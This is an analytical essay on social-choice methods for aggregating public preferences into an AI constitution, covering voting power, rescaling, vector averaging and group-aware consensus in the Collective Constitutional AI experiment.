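The table applies that model to the panel of 333 Americans and 37 people from each of 18 other countries. Each country votes as a bloc, and a principle needs more than half of the votes to pass.

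| Votes for the US and for each other country | Decisiveness of an American | Decisiveness of anyone else | How often an American gets her way | How often anyone else does | Average over all participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0050 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 3 and 1 | 0.0016 | 0.0040 | 63% | 54% | 57% |
| 5 and 1 | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 69% | 52% | 58.0% |
| 9 and 1 | 0.0029 | 0.0005 | 74% | 50% | 58.4% |

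One vote per country equalises satisfaction, and votes in proportion to size give the highest average satisfaction. Of the four options, giving the United States five votes comes closest to equal influence, which here requires it to have nine times the power of any other country. Five votes give it about eight times the power, while nine votes give it about 53 times.

Raising the United States from five votes to nine increases average satisfaction by only 0.4 percentage points, and it reduces the influence of everyone outside the United States by about four fifths. A direct vote of all 999 people would give each person a decisiveness of about 0.0030. That is slightly more than an American has in any row of the table, and more than anyone else has when the United States gets five or nine votes.

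### When groups agree with one another

All these calculations assume that one country's opinions are independent of another's. Beisbart and Hartmann drop this assumption by giving each person's interests up to three components: one shared across a bloc of states, one shared within her own state, and one that is hers alone. They then set each state's weight proportional to a power of its population and search for the power that gives the highest average satisfaction.

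If citizens of a state have identical interests and states are independent, the best power is 1. Adding a component of interests that the whole union shares, with two fifths of the spread of the state component, lowers it to 0.66. This makes sense because each state's vote is now also evidence of what everyone wants, and a small state's vote is as good evidence of that as a large state's.

Countries may well share opinions on AI in this way, for example about whether a chatbot should help someone build a weapon. On such questions, a developer concerned with total satisfaction would have reason to give small countries more votes than their share of the population. But when nearly everyone agrees, the weights will rarely change the result.

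### Choosing a point on a scale

Some questions about a chatbot have more than two possible answers, such as how readily it should refuse risky requests on a scale from 0 to 10. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) study such decisions in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, aiming for equal influence among individuals rather than the highest satisfaction. Each group reports its members' median answer, and the result is the weighted median of those reports. This is the lowest reported answer for which the groups at or below it together hold more than half of the votes.

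Each member of a group of n people has a 1/n chance of being its median member, so equal influence requires the group's chance of supplying the final result to be proportional to n. If all answers are independent, a larger group has an advantage because its median tends to lie closer to the centre of opinion. If one group is four times the size of another, its median is about twice as likely to be in the middle. Giving the larger group twice the votes doubles that chance, so it is about four times as likely to supply the result. The square-root rule therefore also works here, though for a different reason than in yes-or-no votes.

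The advantage disappears if each group also has its own shift, such as a national tendency towards caution. The median of a large group then varies about as much as that of a small one, so votes have to be proportional to group size. If answers and shifts both follow bell curves, the turning point comes when the variance of the shifts is π/(2n) times the variance within groups, where n is the number of people in a group. The standard deviation of the shifts is then about 1/800 of that of individual answers for a group of a million people, and about a fifth for a group of 37.

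In simulations with the populations of US states and EU members, Kurz and colleagues found that as groups began to differ, the best weights moved quickly from the square root of a group's population towards proportionality to its population. They call the assumption of independence "knife-edge", but accept that the designers of a constitution might have moral reasons for ignoring differences between groups.

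### Groups formed from similar answers

Some consultations sort people into opinion clusters based on their answers. The studies of weighted voting discussed here concern states and countries, so applying them to these clusters is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because clustering groups people who answered alike, whereas Gelman and colleagues made the coin-flip model fit by shuffling districts at random.

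If a developer let each cluster vote as a bloc, its members would have very little influence over the statements that define it. In a cluster of 101, a member decides the bloc's vote only when the other 100 split evenly. If each member approves a statement with probability 0.8, the chance of an even split is about 2 in 100 billion. If the statement is unrelated to the clusters and each member approves it with probability 0.5, the chance is about 8 in 100. The right relation between votes and cluster size can therefore differ from statement to statement, and no single set of weights would suit a whole consultation.

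Clusters also tend to oppose one another, because people who disagree end up in different clusters. Beisbart and Hartmann modelled two blocs of states with opposed interests. Average satisfaction was highest when each state's voting weight was proportional to its population raised to a power between 0.78 and 1, depending on the blocs and on how much citizens of a state had in common. This result favours weights closer to proportional (a power of 1) than to square-root (a power of 0.5).

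With only two clusters, however, it hardly matters how many votes each cluster gets. If the clusters have 599 and 401 members, any unequal votes let one cluster decide everything, and equal votes produce a tie whenever the clusters disagree. A developer could hold a lottery like the one for the three groups of unequal size, but with each cluster's chance proportional to its size. In the model where every level of support is equally likely, each person would then have the same decisiveness, 1 in 1,000.

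The developer also cannot defend square-root votes for clusters by appealing to a veil of ignorance. Behind the veil, nobody knows anyone's opinions, so nobody could tell which cluster a person belongs to.

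## Averaging preferences instead of counting group votes

When countries report approval rates instead of voting as blocs, individuals have equal influence only if each country is weighted in proportion to its size. The same is true of any average, such as an average rating on a scale from 0 to 10.

If a group of n people has weight w and one member raises her rating by a point, her group's average rises by 1/n and the final score rises by w/n. When the weights add up to 1, w/n is the same for everyone only if each group's weight is n/N, where N is the total number of people.

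Multiplying a group's average by n/N gives the sum of its members' ratings divided by N. Adding these values over all groups gives the average of all N ratings, which is the same result the developer would have got without groups.

A developer therefore can't use groups to change an average while keeping everyone's influence equal. Weighting groups in proportion to their size gives the same average as ignoring the groups, and any other weights give some people more influence than others, as with the groups of 900 and 100.

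The n in the formula is the number of people who answered the question, which can differ from the size of the group. In the CoVal dataset, each prompt had about 17 raters. If six of them were American and one was Japanese, equal country weights would give the Japanese rater six times the influence of each American on that prompt. Weights based on each country's share of all participants would not fix this, because the mix of raters varies from prompt to prompt.

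### What a group has to report

The two steps give the same result as the single step because the group sums add up to the overall sum. If each group reports the sum of its ratings and the number of people who gave them, the developer can calculate the overall average without seeing any individual's answer.

The median of group medians can differ from the median of all individual ratings. Suppose three groups of three people give the ratings (1, 5, 5), (1, 5, 5) and (1, 1, 1). The group medians are 5, 5 and 1, and their median is 5. But five of the nine people gave a 1, so the median of all nine ratings is 1. The group averages are 11/3, 11/3 and 1, and their average is 25/9, the same as the average of all nine ratings.

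Winners and rankings can't be added together, but the points used to determine them can. *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* (Merlin, 2003) describes scoring rules, which give an option a fixed number of points for each place in a person's ranking and choose the option with the highest total. With three options, the Borda count gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third.

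Suppose three groups of five people rank options A, B and C. In each of groups 1 and 3, three people rank them A, C, B and two rank them C, A, B. In group 2, three rank them B, C, A and two C, B, A.

| | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Group 3 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 21 |

C wins, although every group puts it second. If each group reported only its winner, A would win two groups to one. If each group reported its full ranking and the developer applied Borda count, A would win again, with four points to C's three and B's two. The rankings don't show that A beat C by only one point in groups 1 and 3 but lost to it by seven in group 2.

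Choosing the option with the most points satisfies what social choice theorists call consistency: if two separate groups would each choose an option, the two groups combined must choose it too. John Smith in 1973 and Peyton Young in 1974 and 1975 proved that, for rankings, the only consistent rules that also satisfy anonymity and neutrality are scoring rules, including those that break ties with a further scoring rule. Merlin considers Young's proof shorter and clearer.

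Instant runoff satisfies anonymity and neutrality but is not consistent. In one group of 13, six people put B first, four put A first, and three put C first and A second. Instant runoff eliminates C, and A beats B by seven to six. In a second group of 13, B and C trade places, so A beats C by seven to six. When the groups are combined, A has eight first places while B and C have nine each, so instant runoff eliminates A first, although A won in both groups.

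Consistency only concerns groups that agree. Two groups with a median of 5 also have a combined median of 5, so medians pass this test even though they failed in the example where the groups disagreed. A developer can still calculate the overall median in two steps if each group reports more than its own median. The median is the point on the scale with the smallest total distance from everyone's ratings, so each group can report its total distance from each point, and the developer can add these totals. In the example, the ratings in each of the first two groups are a total of 8 away from 1 and 4 away from 5, while the third group's are 0 away from 1 and 12 away from 5. The sums are 16 for 1 and 20 for 5, so the developer correctly chooses 1 over 5.

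Smith and Young assume that people submit rankings. In *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, Myerson drops this assumption and extends the result to ballots that assign points directly, such as approvals and ratings. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko use consistency to characterise scoring rules that elect a committee, a task much like choosing a list of principles for an AI constitution.

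### People who use more of the scale

The formula w/n gives a person's influence per point, but some people's ratings are further apart than others'. Suppose four people rate two answers from 0 to 10. Three of them give A a 4 and B a 6, and the fourth gives A a 10 and B a 0. A wins by an average of 5.5 to 4.5, although three of the four people prefer B. All four have the same influence per point, but the fourth person's ratings are ten points apart and the others' are two points apart.

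This result is reasonable if the fourth person cares five times as much as each of the others. But she may just tend to use the ends of scales, and the ratings alone can't show which is true.

A developer can remove such differences by rescaling each person's ratings before averaging them. Range rescaling subtracts a person's lowest rating from all her ratings and divides by the gap between her highest and lowest, so that everyone's ratings run from 0 to 1. Variance rescaling subtracts her average and divides by her standard deviation, so that everyone's ratings have the same spread. With only two options, both methods make every preference the same size. Averaging the rescaled ratings is then equivalent to majority rule, so B wins by three to one.

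### The argument for equal say

With more options, the two methods can give different results. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for normalizing by variance. They mostly discuss someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to combine the theories' verdicts, but they make the same claim about combining individuals' preferences. Under their principle of equal say, theories in which a person has equal confidence must have equal influence on her decisions.

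A theory that rates every option the same has no effect on the decision. A theory's influence can therefore be measured by how far its ratings are from being all equal. The nearest set of equal ratings puts every option at the theory's average, and the straight-line distance to it is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations from that average. For a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories have equal influence when their ratings have equal variance.

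Other measures of distance support other methods. Equal say requires equal ranges if distance means the largest single deviation, and equal average deviations from the median if it means the sum of the absolute deviations. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice, so they add an argument from voting power. They ask how much the decision would improve, by a theory's standards, if the decision-maker became slightly more confident in that theory. This improvement depends on how likely the extra confidence is to change the decision and on how much better the new decision would be. Variance rescaling is the only method that makes the improvement equal for every theory.

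Under range rescaling, a very unlikely theory can determine almost every decision. In one example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism on which outcomes range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range rescaling stretches the gap between lying and not lying to match the whole utilitarian range, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer to save her family.

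The same problem can arise with ratings of a chatbot. Suppose one participant gives five criteria a 10 and five a 0, while another gives one criterion a 10, one a 0 and the other eight a 5. Both have a range of 10, so range rescaling scales their ratings by the same factor. Both also average 5, but all ten of the first participant's ratings are five points from that average, while only two of the second's are. Their standard deviations are therefore 5 and about 2.2. After variance rescaling, each of the second participant's two strong opinions counts about 2.2 times as much as any one of the first participant's ten.

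### Objections to rescaling

Some people have more at stake than others. Someone who relies on a chatbot for medical information may care far more about its answers than someone who uses it for recipes, and rescaling erases that difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who write mainly about theories, consider a related objection, that a decision-maker can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If that is right, the case for equal say is stronger for people than for theories, but it still has to be weighed against the claim that those with more at stake should count for more.

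Rescaling also makes the choice between two options depend on what else people rate. Suppose two people rate A 10, B 8 and C 0, and a third rates B 10, C 5 and A 0. Without rescaling, B beats A by 26 points to 20 whether or not C is available. With range rescaling, A wins by 2 to 1 if A and B are the only options. Adding C shrinks the first two people's preference for A over B to a fifth of what it was, so B beats A by 2.6 to 2, with C last at 0.5.

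Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any method that rescales separately for each decision can produce a cycle, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. They therefore prefer to rescale once, over all the decisions a person might face. They admit that this is much harder in practice, since it requires her opinions on options she was never asked about. A developer could approximate it by rescaling over all the prompts a participant reviewed, but if she reviewed only five, the result would depend heavily on which five she got.

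Participants can also exploit rescaling by misreporting their ratings. If one of the two people who prefer A dishonestly lowers her rating of B from 8 to 0, A wins by 2 to 1.8. Variance rescaling gives the same winners as range rescaling at each stage of this example. The blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by someone who worked on the question with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that any rescaling that respects unanimous preferences is vulnerable to both lying and the effect of extra options, unless it gives one person all the power. The post also concedes that the group's search for a clearly best method in a certain sense failed.

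Equal say also conflicts with equal marginal influence. Suppose one person's ratings run from 4 to 6 and another's run from 0 to 10. Under range rescaling, a one-point change to a rating in the middle of the range moves the result five times as far for the first person as for the second. A person who rates everything 7 has no say, but raising a single rating to 8 gives her as much say as anyone. A developer has to decide whether equality applies to each point on the scale or to each person's whole set of opinions.

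### Averaging directions

Even when everyone has an equal say in an average, a minority can get less than its share of the decisions that follow from it. One example comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should harm when it can't avoid an accident. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used about 18 million of these choices by 1.3 million people to estimate a preference vector for each person, which lists the weights she gives to features such as the number and age of the victims. An option's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. They averaged everyone's vectors to get one scoring rule for the car.

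In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed this averaging in a model with two groups, where all members of a group have the same vector. Every vector has length 1, which prevents anyone from having undue influence, as Feffer explains in a summary of the study. This amounts to variance rescaling, because the options in their model are spread evenly in all directions, so vectors of equal length produce scores with equal variance.

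The car chooses whichever option scores higher, which depends on the direction of the average vector, not its length. Two vectors at an angle of φ degrees rank φ/180 of all pairs of options differently, so vectors at right angles differ on half of them. The share of disputed decisions that go the minority's way is therefore the angle between the average and the majority's vector, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors.

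Suppose the minority is 30% of the population and its vector is at right angles to the majority's. The average goes 0.7 units in the majority's direction and 0.3 in the minority's, so it lies 23.2° from the majority's vector. The minority therefore wins 23.2/90, or about 26%, of the disputes. The table shows the results for other angles with the same minority share, using the formula that Feffer and colleagues derive.

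| Angle between the groups | Decisions in dispute | Angle from the majority to the average | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 7.3° | 4.3% |

The minority's share of the decisions shrinks because opposed vectors cancel. When the minority's vector points almost directly away from the majority's, adding it makes the average much shorter but barely changes its direction, and the average's length doesn't affect any decisions. Giving everyone equal weight in the average therefore doesn't guarantee the minority a proportional share of the decisions.

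Feffer and colleagues made their groups uniform to simplify the analysis, and argue that the problem would not simply disappear if members of a group disagreed. The model also assumes that people can report their vectors directly, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues had to estimate them from a few choices per person. The assumption that options differ equally in all directions is probably the least realistic. If most real dilemmas depended on features to which both groups give the same weight, such as the number of deaths, the groups would disagree less often than the angles suggest.

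### Misreporting a direction

Giving all vectors the same length stops people from exaggerating how strongly they feel, but not from exaggerating their direction. The majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly where the majority wants, whatever the minority reports.

In the example with groups at right angles, the majority can report a vector tilted 25.4° away from the minority's. The sideways part of this report is 0.7 × sin 25.4°, or 0.3, which cancels the minority's 0.3. The minority's share of the disputes then falls from 26% to zero. The minority can't do better by changing its own report, because that report is already at right angles to the average, which is the direction that turns the average furthest towards the minority. This pair of reports is an equilibrium, since neither group would want to change its report on its own.

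Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium. An equilibrium exists whenever the angle between the groups is below about 155° for a minority of 30%, or about 125° for a minority of 45%. Above these limits, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, so the outcome is unpredictable.

They argue informally that group members can reach this outcome without coordinating, as long as they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Participants in a survey on chatbots would rarely know either, so the result shows what well-informed groups could do and doesn't predict what survey participants will do. The outcome would be more likely if a developer published running results and let people revise their answers.

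Two alternatives discourage lying better, but both have drawbacks. Taking the median of each feature's weight gives no individual a reason to lie, but with two uniform groups the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship, which draws one person by lot and follows her preferences, also gives no one a reason to lie, and it gives the minority a 30% chance of deciding. But if the developer applies a single draw to every decision, the minority wins either all of the disputes or none.

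### The angular mean

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, looked for a fixed scoring rule that treats minorities proportionally over many decisions. The ordinary average of unit vectors points in the direction that minimises the weighted sum of squared straight-line distances to them. Their alternative, the angular mean, minimises the weighted sum of squared angles.

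For the two groups above, the angular mean minimises 0.7t² + 0.3(φ − t)², where t is the angle between the result and the majority's vector. The minimum is at t = 0.3φ, so the minority wins exactly 30% of the disputes at any angle φ below 180°. When the groups are 170° apart, the angular mean lies 51° from the majority, compared with 7.3° for the ordinary average.

For any number of groups, Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean is at most (1 − α) × 180° from the vector of a group that makes up a share α of the population. Since the angle determines how often two vectors disagree, each group agrees with at least a share α of the resulting comparisons, provided that options are again spread evenly in all directions. The proof is by contradiction. If a group were farther away than this, a direction on the other side of its vector would have a smaller sum of squared angles, but the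 angular mean is defined as the direction that minimizes this sum.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it counts all comparisons, including those on which the groups agree. If a 30% minority's preferences are at right angles to the majority's, the minority agrees with the ordinary average on 63% of comparisons, more than twice what the standard requires. The ordinary average fails the standard for a minority of that size only when the two groups' preferences are more than about 146° apart.

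Baharav and colleagues tested five rules on preference vectors from three studies: 137 people from the Moral Machine, 404 who judged which patients should receive donated kidneys, and 19 who judged which recipients should get donated food. The rules were the ordinary average, the angular mean, the geometric median (which minimises total straight-line distance), Borda count, and Proportional Sequential Borda. The last rule ranks options one at a time and reduces the weight of people whose preferences contributed to earlier picks.

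The choice of rule made little difference on the original data. The average angle between two people's vectors was 21° in the Moral Machine data, 57° in the kidney data and 62° in the food data. In all three, the ordinary average was within about 1° of the angular mean. Under every rule, the person who agreed least with the result agreed with about 81% of comparisons in the Moral Machine data, 33% in the kidney data and 58% in the food data.

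To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features in each dataset on which people's vectors differed most. The table shows how often the worst-off person then agreed with the result, divided by her proportional share. Each person counts separately, so that share is one divided by the number of people. A value below 1 means she agreed with the result less often than her share.

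| Two-feature data | Proportional share | Ordinary average | Angular mean | Geometric median | Borda count | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food (19 people) | 5.3% | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Kidneys (404 people) | 0.25% | 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 11 | 76 |
| Moral Machine (137 people) | 0.73% | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 30 |

Of the first three rules, which are fixed, only the angular mean meets the standard on every dataset. It improves on the ordinary average by a factor of about 11 for kidneys, 5 for the Moral Machine and 1.5 for food. Even so, the worst-off person still agrees with the outcome of less than 1% of comparisons in the kidney data, where the multiple is 3.3, and about 1.4% in the Moral Machine data, where it is 1.9. The standard requires very little for one person among hundreds and becomes demanding only when many people share the same vector.

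Borda count and Proportional Sequential Borda hold a new vote on each set of options instead of applying a fixed rule. This lets Proportional Sequential Borda raise the worst-off person's agreement to about 19% in the kidney data and 22% in the Moral Machine data. A fixed rule is easier to inspect and treats similar cases the same way, but Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed scoring rule of this kind can guarantee proportionality within every set of options. The shortfall shrinks quickly as the sets get larger.

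Routine choices about how to report and combine group vectors can also undo equal influence. Suppose each person's preference is a vector of length 1. All 100 people in one group point north, while in another group of 100, half point 60° north of east and half point 60° south of east. The second group's average points east with a length of only 0.5, because its members' vectors partly cancel out. The average of all 200 people lies 26.6° from north. If each group reports only the direction of its average and the developer gives both directions equal length, the result lies 45° from north, and members of the divided group have twice the influence of members of the united group.

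The angular mean of a population generally can't be calculated from the angular means of its groups. If three people's vectors are at right angles to one another, like the edges that meet at the corner of a box, their angular mean lies 35.3° above the plane of the first two. But if the first two form a group and report their own angular mean, which gets a weight of two thirds, the result lies only 30° above that plane. With the ordinary average, groups could report the sums of their members' vectors without changing the result. A developer who wants the angular mean's more proportional decisions has to collect every individual's vector and combine them all in one step.

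## Multiplying approval rates across opinion groups

When a developer averages ratings, strong support in one group can make up for weak support in another. To limit this, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used group-aware consensus (GAC) when they chose principles for an AI constitution in 2023. GAC multiplies a statement's approval rates in the separate opinion groups, so a statement that one group rejects gets a low score however popular it is elsewhere. Multiplying usually gives a member of a small group more influence than a member of a large one, by an amount that depends on how both groups voted.

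### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

For the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a survey company recruited 1,002 people who matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography. Every participant had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family in the previous few months, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam.

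The participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on one another's statements. Each person saw one statement at a time and chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes she could add statements of her own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but that is the number of votes per contributed statement.)

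The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a constitution can't change, such as whether the model knows about current events, which left 275 statements. Polis's standard method sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by GAC. They worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution, which put the cut-off at a GAC of 0.723. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, they had 75 principles, compared with Anthropic's 58. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped.

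Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in mathematics and language. People who chatted with both found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The model with the public's constitution gave answers to opinion polls that were slightly less like those of Americans of every political leaning, which the researchers attributed to it declining to answer more often. These results don't show what effect GAC had, because the researchers didn't train a third model on the statements with the highest overall approval.

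### What one vote does to a product

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software estimates a group's approval rate for a statement:

approval rate = (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes).

Both counts include only the group's votes on that statement. GAC is the product of these rates over all the groups. The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate, so a group with no votes gets a rate of 1/2, and a group with a single agree vote gets 2/3 instead of 1. The count of all votes includes passes, so a pass lowers the rate as much as a disagree vote does.

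If everyone votes and the groups are large, the smoothing hardly matters and we can leave it out. When one member of a group of n people switches to "agree", her group's approval rate rises by 1/n, so GAC rises by 1/n times the product of the other groups' approval rates. Her marginal influence therefore depends on the size of her own group and on the opinions of people in the others.

Suppose there are 800 people in one group and 200 in the other.

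| Approval in the large and small groups | Overall approval | GAC | Effect of one more approval in the large group | Effect of one more approval in the small group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 78% | 0.27 | 0.0004 | 0.0045 | 12 |
| 60% and 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.0008 | 0.0030 | 4 |
| 30% and 90% | 42% | 0.27 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 1.3 |

The statement with 60% approval outranks the one with 78%, which only ties with a statement that most people don't support.

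An extra approval raises GAC by its current value divided by the number of approvals the group already has. For the first statement, the large group has 720 approvals and the small group has 60, so an extra approval from the small group raises GAC 12 times as much as one from the large group. Everyone has the same influence only if both groups contain the same number of approvers, as when 20% of the 800 and 80% of the 200 approve, which is 160 people in each group. If fewer than 160 of the large group approve and the small group's approvals stay the same, members of the large group have more influence.

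With two groups, GAC equals the square of their average approval rate minus the square of half the gap between their rates. For the first statement, this is 0.6² − 0.3² = 0.27. GAC is therefore much like an average that weights the groups equally, with a penalty for disagreement between them. The first two statements have the same average rate of 60%, so only the penalty determines which ranks higher. Equal group weights alone produce a ratio of four to one. For the first statement, the penalty raises this to twelve to one because one group's approval rate is three times the other's.

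Weighting groups by size gives everyone equal influence on an average, but no fixed weights can do this for a product. A developer could raise each group's approval rate to a power equal to its share of the participants. The first statement would then score 0.9^0.8 × 0.3^0.2, or about 0.72, and the second 0.60, so the more popular statement would win. But on the first statement, a member of the small group would still have three times the influence of a member of the large group. Removing that difference would require changing the powers for every statement.

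### A veto for every group

An approval rate can't exceed 100%, so the product of two rates can't exceed the lower one. With a threshold of 0.723, any group whose approval rate is below 72.3% therefore blocks a statement, whatever the group's size and however strongly everyone else supports the statement.

In the example, 56 members of the small group can block a statement by voting "disagree" or "pass", even if everyone else approves and overall support is 94.4%. The large group needs 222 such votes to block a statement that the small group supports unanimously. A statement with about 78% overall support can therefore pass while another with 94% fails.

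If both groups approve equally, each needs a rate of 85%. At 80% in each, the score is only 0.64. Anthropic's blog post on the experiment, also called *Collective Constitutional AI*, says that the selected statements passed a threshold of consensus "within both groups", which could suggest a separate test for each group. GAC differs from separate tests because higher approval in one group can make up for lower approval in the other. A statement with about 80% approval in one group passes if it has 90% in the other.

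Decisiveness is also unequal. Suppose each of the 1,000 people approves a statement with probability 0.85, so that it is about as likely to pass as to fail. A member of the small group then has about a 7% chance of casting the deciding vote, and a member of the large group about 1.8%. If the developer counted everyone together and required 85% approval, each person would have a chance of about 3.5%. (The coin-flip model is no use here, because it puts GAC near 0.25 and almost nobody's vote would ever matter.)

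The researchers set the threshold at 72.3% to get a constitution about as long as Anthropic's, because they thought training was then more likely to work. They did not choose it as the right level of protection for a minority. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, the threshold would have been lower and each group's veto weaker. Because the number of ideas was fixed, people who raise one statement above the threshold may also push another below it.

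As an alternative to the cut-off, the paper mentions keeping every statement and using those with higher GAC more often in training. No group would then have an outright veto, but GAC's unequal marginal influence would carry over to every principle. With the cut-off, by contrast, a statement with a GAC of 0.95 counts no more than one that barely passed.

A minority can veto a principle it dislikes, but it needs the majority's support to include one it wants, because the majority has a veto too. Two of the 21 initial statements written by the organisers failed for lack of agreement between the groups. One would have told the model to put the common good above individual rights, and the other to put individual liberty above collective welfare. The finished constitution gives neither priority, so how a model handles such a conflict depends on the rest of its training. The principles that passed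 include instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable", which few people in any group would oppose.

### An equal ability to vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that a fair process for choosing an AI's principles shouldn't give anyone an arbitrary advantage. The paper presents its method as one approach to this because every participant had "an equal ability to express their views and vote".

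Participants had roughly equal opportunities to vote. Everyone used the same website under the same rules, although Small and colleagues note that people who arrive early can't vote on later statements unless they come back. But their votes had unequal effects. In a consultation with groups of 800 and 200, one person's vote could move a statement's score four or twelve times as far as another person's vote on the same statement.

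The paper uses GAC because it helps protect against the "tyranny of the majority". That is an argument for unequal influence, because a small group can stop a statement that a large majority wants only if its members' votes count for more. The two claims are compatible only if equality applies to casting votes and not to combining them. Gabriel's standard is more demanding because it covers the whole process of choosing the principles. GAC could still meet it if the small group's advantage isn't arbitrary, which depends partly on how people end up in their groups.

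The paper doesn't report how many of the 1,002 participants were in each group, so the ratio of influence in the experiment can't be calculated from the text, but it can be bounded for the chosen statements. Both groups' approval rates for these were at least 72.3%, so neither rate was more than 1.38 times the other. If the groups had been split 80 to 20 and members of both had been equally likely to vote on a statement, the ratio of influence for a chosen statement would have been between about 2.9 and 5.5. If the groups had been equal in size, it would have been below 1.4. A ratio of twelve could only have arisen for statements that were far from passing.

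The choice of rule also mattered less because agreement was broad. The average GAC was 0.64, which corresponds to 80% approval in each group, and on most statements either agreement or disagreement was clearly more common. Using a direct count instead of GAC would probably have led to many of the same principles, with differences mainly on the contested ones.

### Who happened to vote

The calculations with 800 and 200 people assume that everyone votes on every statement, but the actual voting was much sparser. If all 38,252 votes had been on the 275 remaining statements, each statement would have had about 139 voters on average, and each person would have voted on about one statement in seven.

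With an 80–20 split, about 111 of a statement's voters would come from the large group and 28 from the small one. If 85% of each group supports the statement, one vote in the small group moves GAC by about 0.028, and one in the large group by about 0.007. Each figure is several times what it would be if everyone had voted, so the people who happened to see a statement had most of the influence on its score.

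This also makes GAC noisy. If the voters are a random sample of their groups, the typical sampling error for such a statement is about 0.06. The median GAC was 0.70, close to the cut-off of 0.723, so some statements could easily have fallen on the other side if Polis had shown them to different people.

The voters weren't quite a random sample either. Small and colleagues explain that Polis is more likely to show a statement if it is new, if people tend to agree with it and seldom pass, or if votes on it would help sort participants. Statements therefore collect different numbers of votes, and each vote on a rarely shown statement moves its score more. Smoothing also slightly disadvantages a group with few voters. If every voter approves, the estimated rate is 97% for the group of 28 and 99% for the group of 111.

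### How the software forms the groups

The Polis software must assign each participant to a group before anyone can multiply the groups' approval rates. It records votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, where "agree" is 1, "disagree" is −1 and "pass" is 0. Principal components analysis finds the two directions in which the rows vary most, and Polis uses these as the axes of a map of participants. The k-means algorithm then groups the participants by assigning each one to the nearest group centre on the map. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number for which people are most similar within groups and most different between them.

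A 2015 consultation in Taiwan on regulating Uber shows the method at its best. Close to 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and Polis kept the 1,238 who cast at least seven votes. It found one group that favoured Uber and one that opposed it, and these matched recognisable sides in the dispute. Both groups supported measures such as compulsory liability insurance for drivers, so a high GAC helped identify policies that neither side would oppose. But the map captured only about 28% of the variation in votes, so the groups reflected a small part of what participants had said.

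The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes Polis's groups as a way for participants to see where they stand relative to people who think differently, and to find common ground. A rough division may be good enough for these purposes. Polis's developers did not design the groups mainly to share out influence, but when the groups are used to determine which principles pass, every choice in the clustering becomes part of the voting rule.

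#### The number of groups

Suppose the software divides the 800 into two groups of 400 that approve two statements at the same rates as before.

| | Approval among the 800 | Approval among the 200 | Overall approval | GAC with two groups | GAC with three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 90% | 60% | 84% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Second statement | 70% | 80% | 72% | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Splitting the 800 people into two groups moves the first statement above the second because their approval rate now enters the product twice, although nobody has changed a vote. For the first statement, a member of the 200 had six times the influence of a member of the 800 before the split and three times after it.

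More groups also mean more vetoes. With five groups, a statement would need about 94% approval in each to reach a GAC of 0.723, compared with 85% in each of two groups. In a new consultation, the developer might lower the threshold to get the same number of principles, but how the statements rank would still depend on the number of groups.

#### Statements that people didn't answer

K-means needs a complete table, so Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. In Anthropic's experiment, at least 86% of the cells for the 275 statements must have been empty. If the researchers filled them in the standard way, the groups were computed from a table in which about six of every seven entries were averages of other people's answers.

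Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who cast few votes towards the middle of the map. Polis corrects for this by multiplying a person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements the person voted on. For someone who voted on 38 of 275 statements, the factor is about 2.7. Small and colleagues call the approach "somewhat ad hoc" and acknowledge that it relies on assumptions that Polis violates when it chooses which statements to show.

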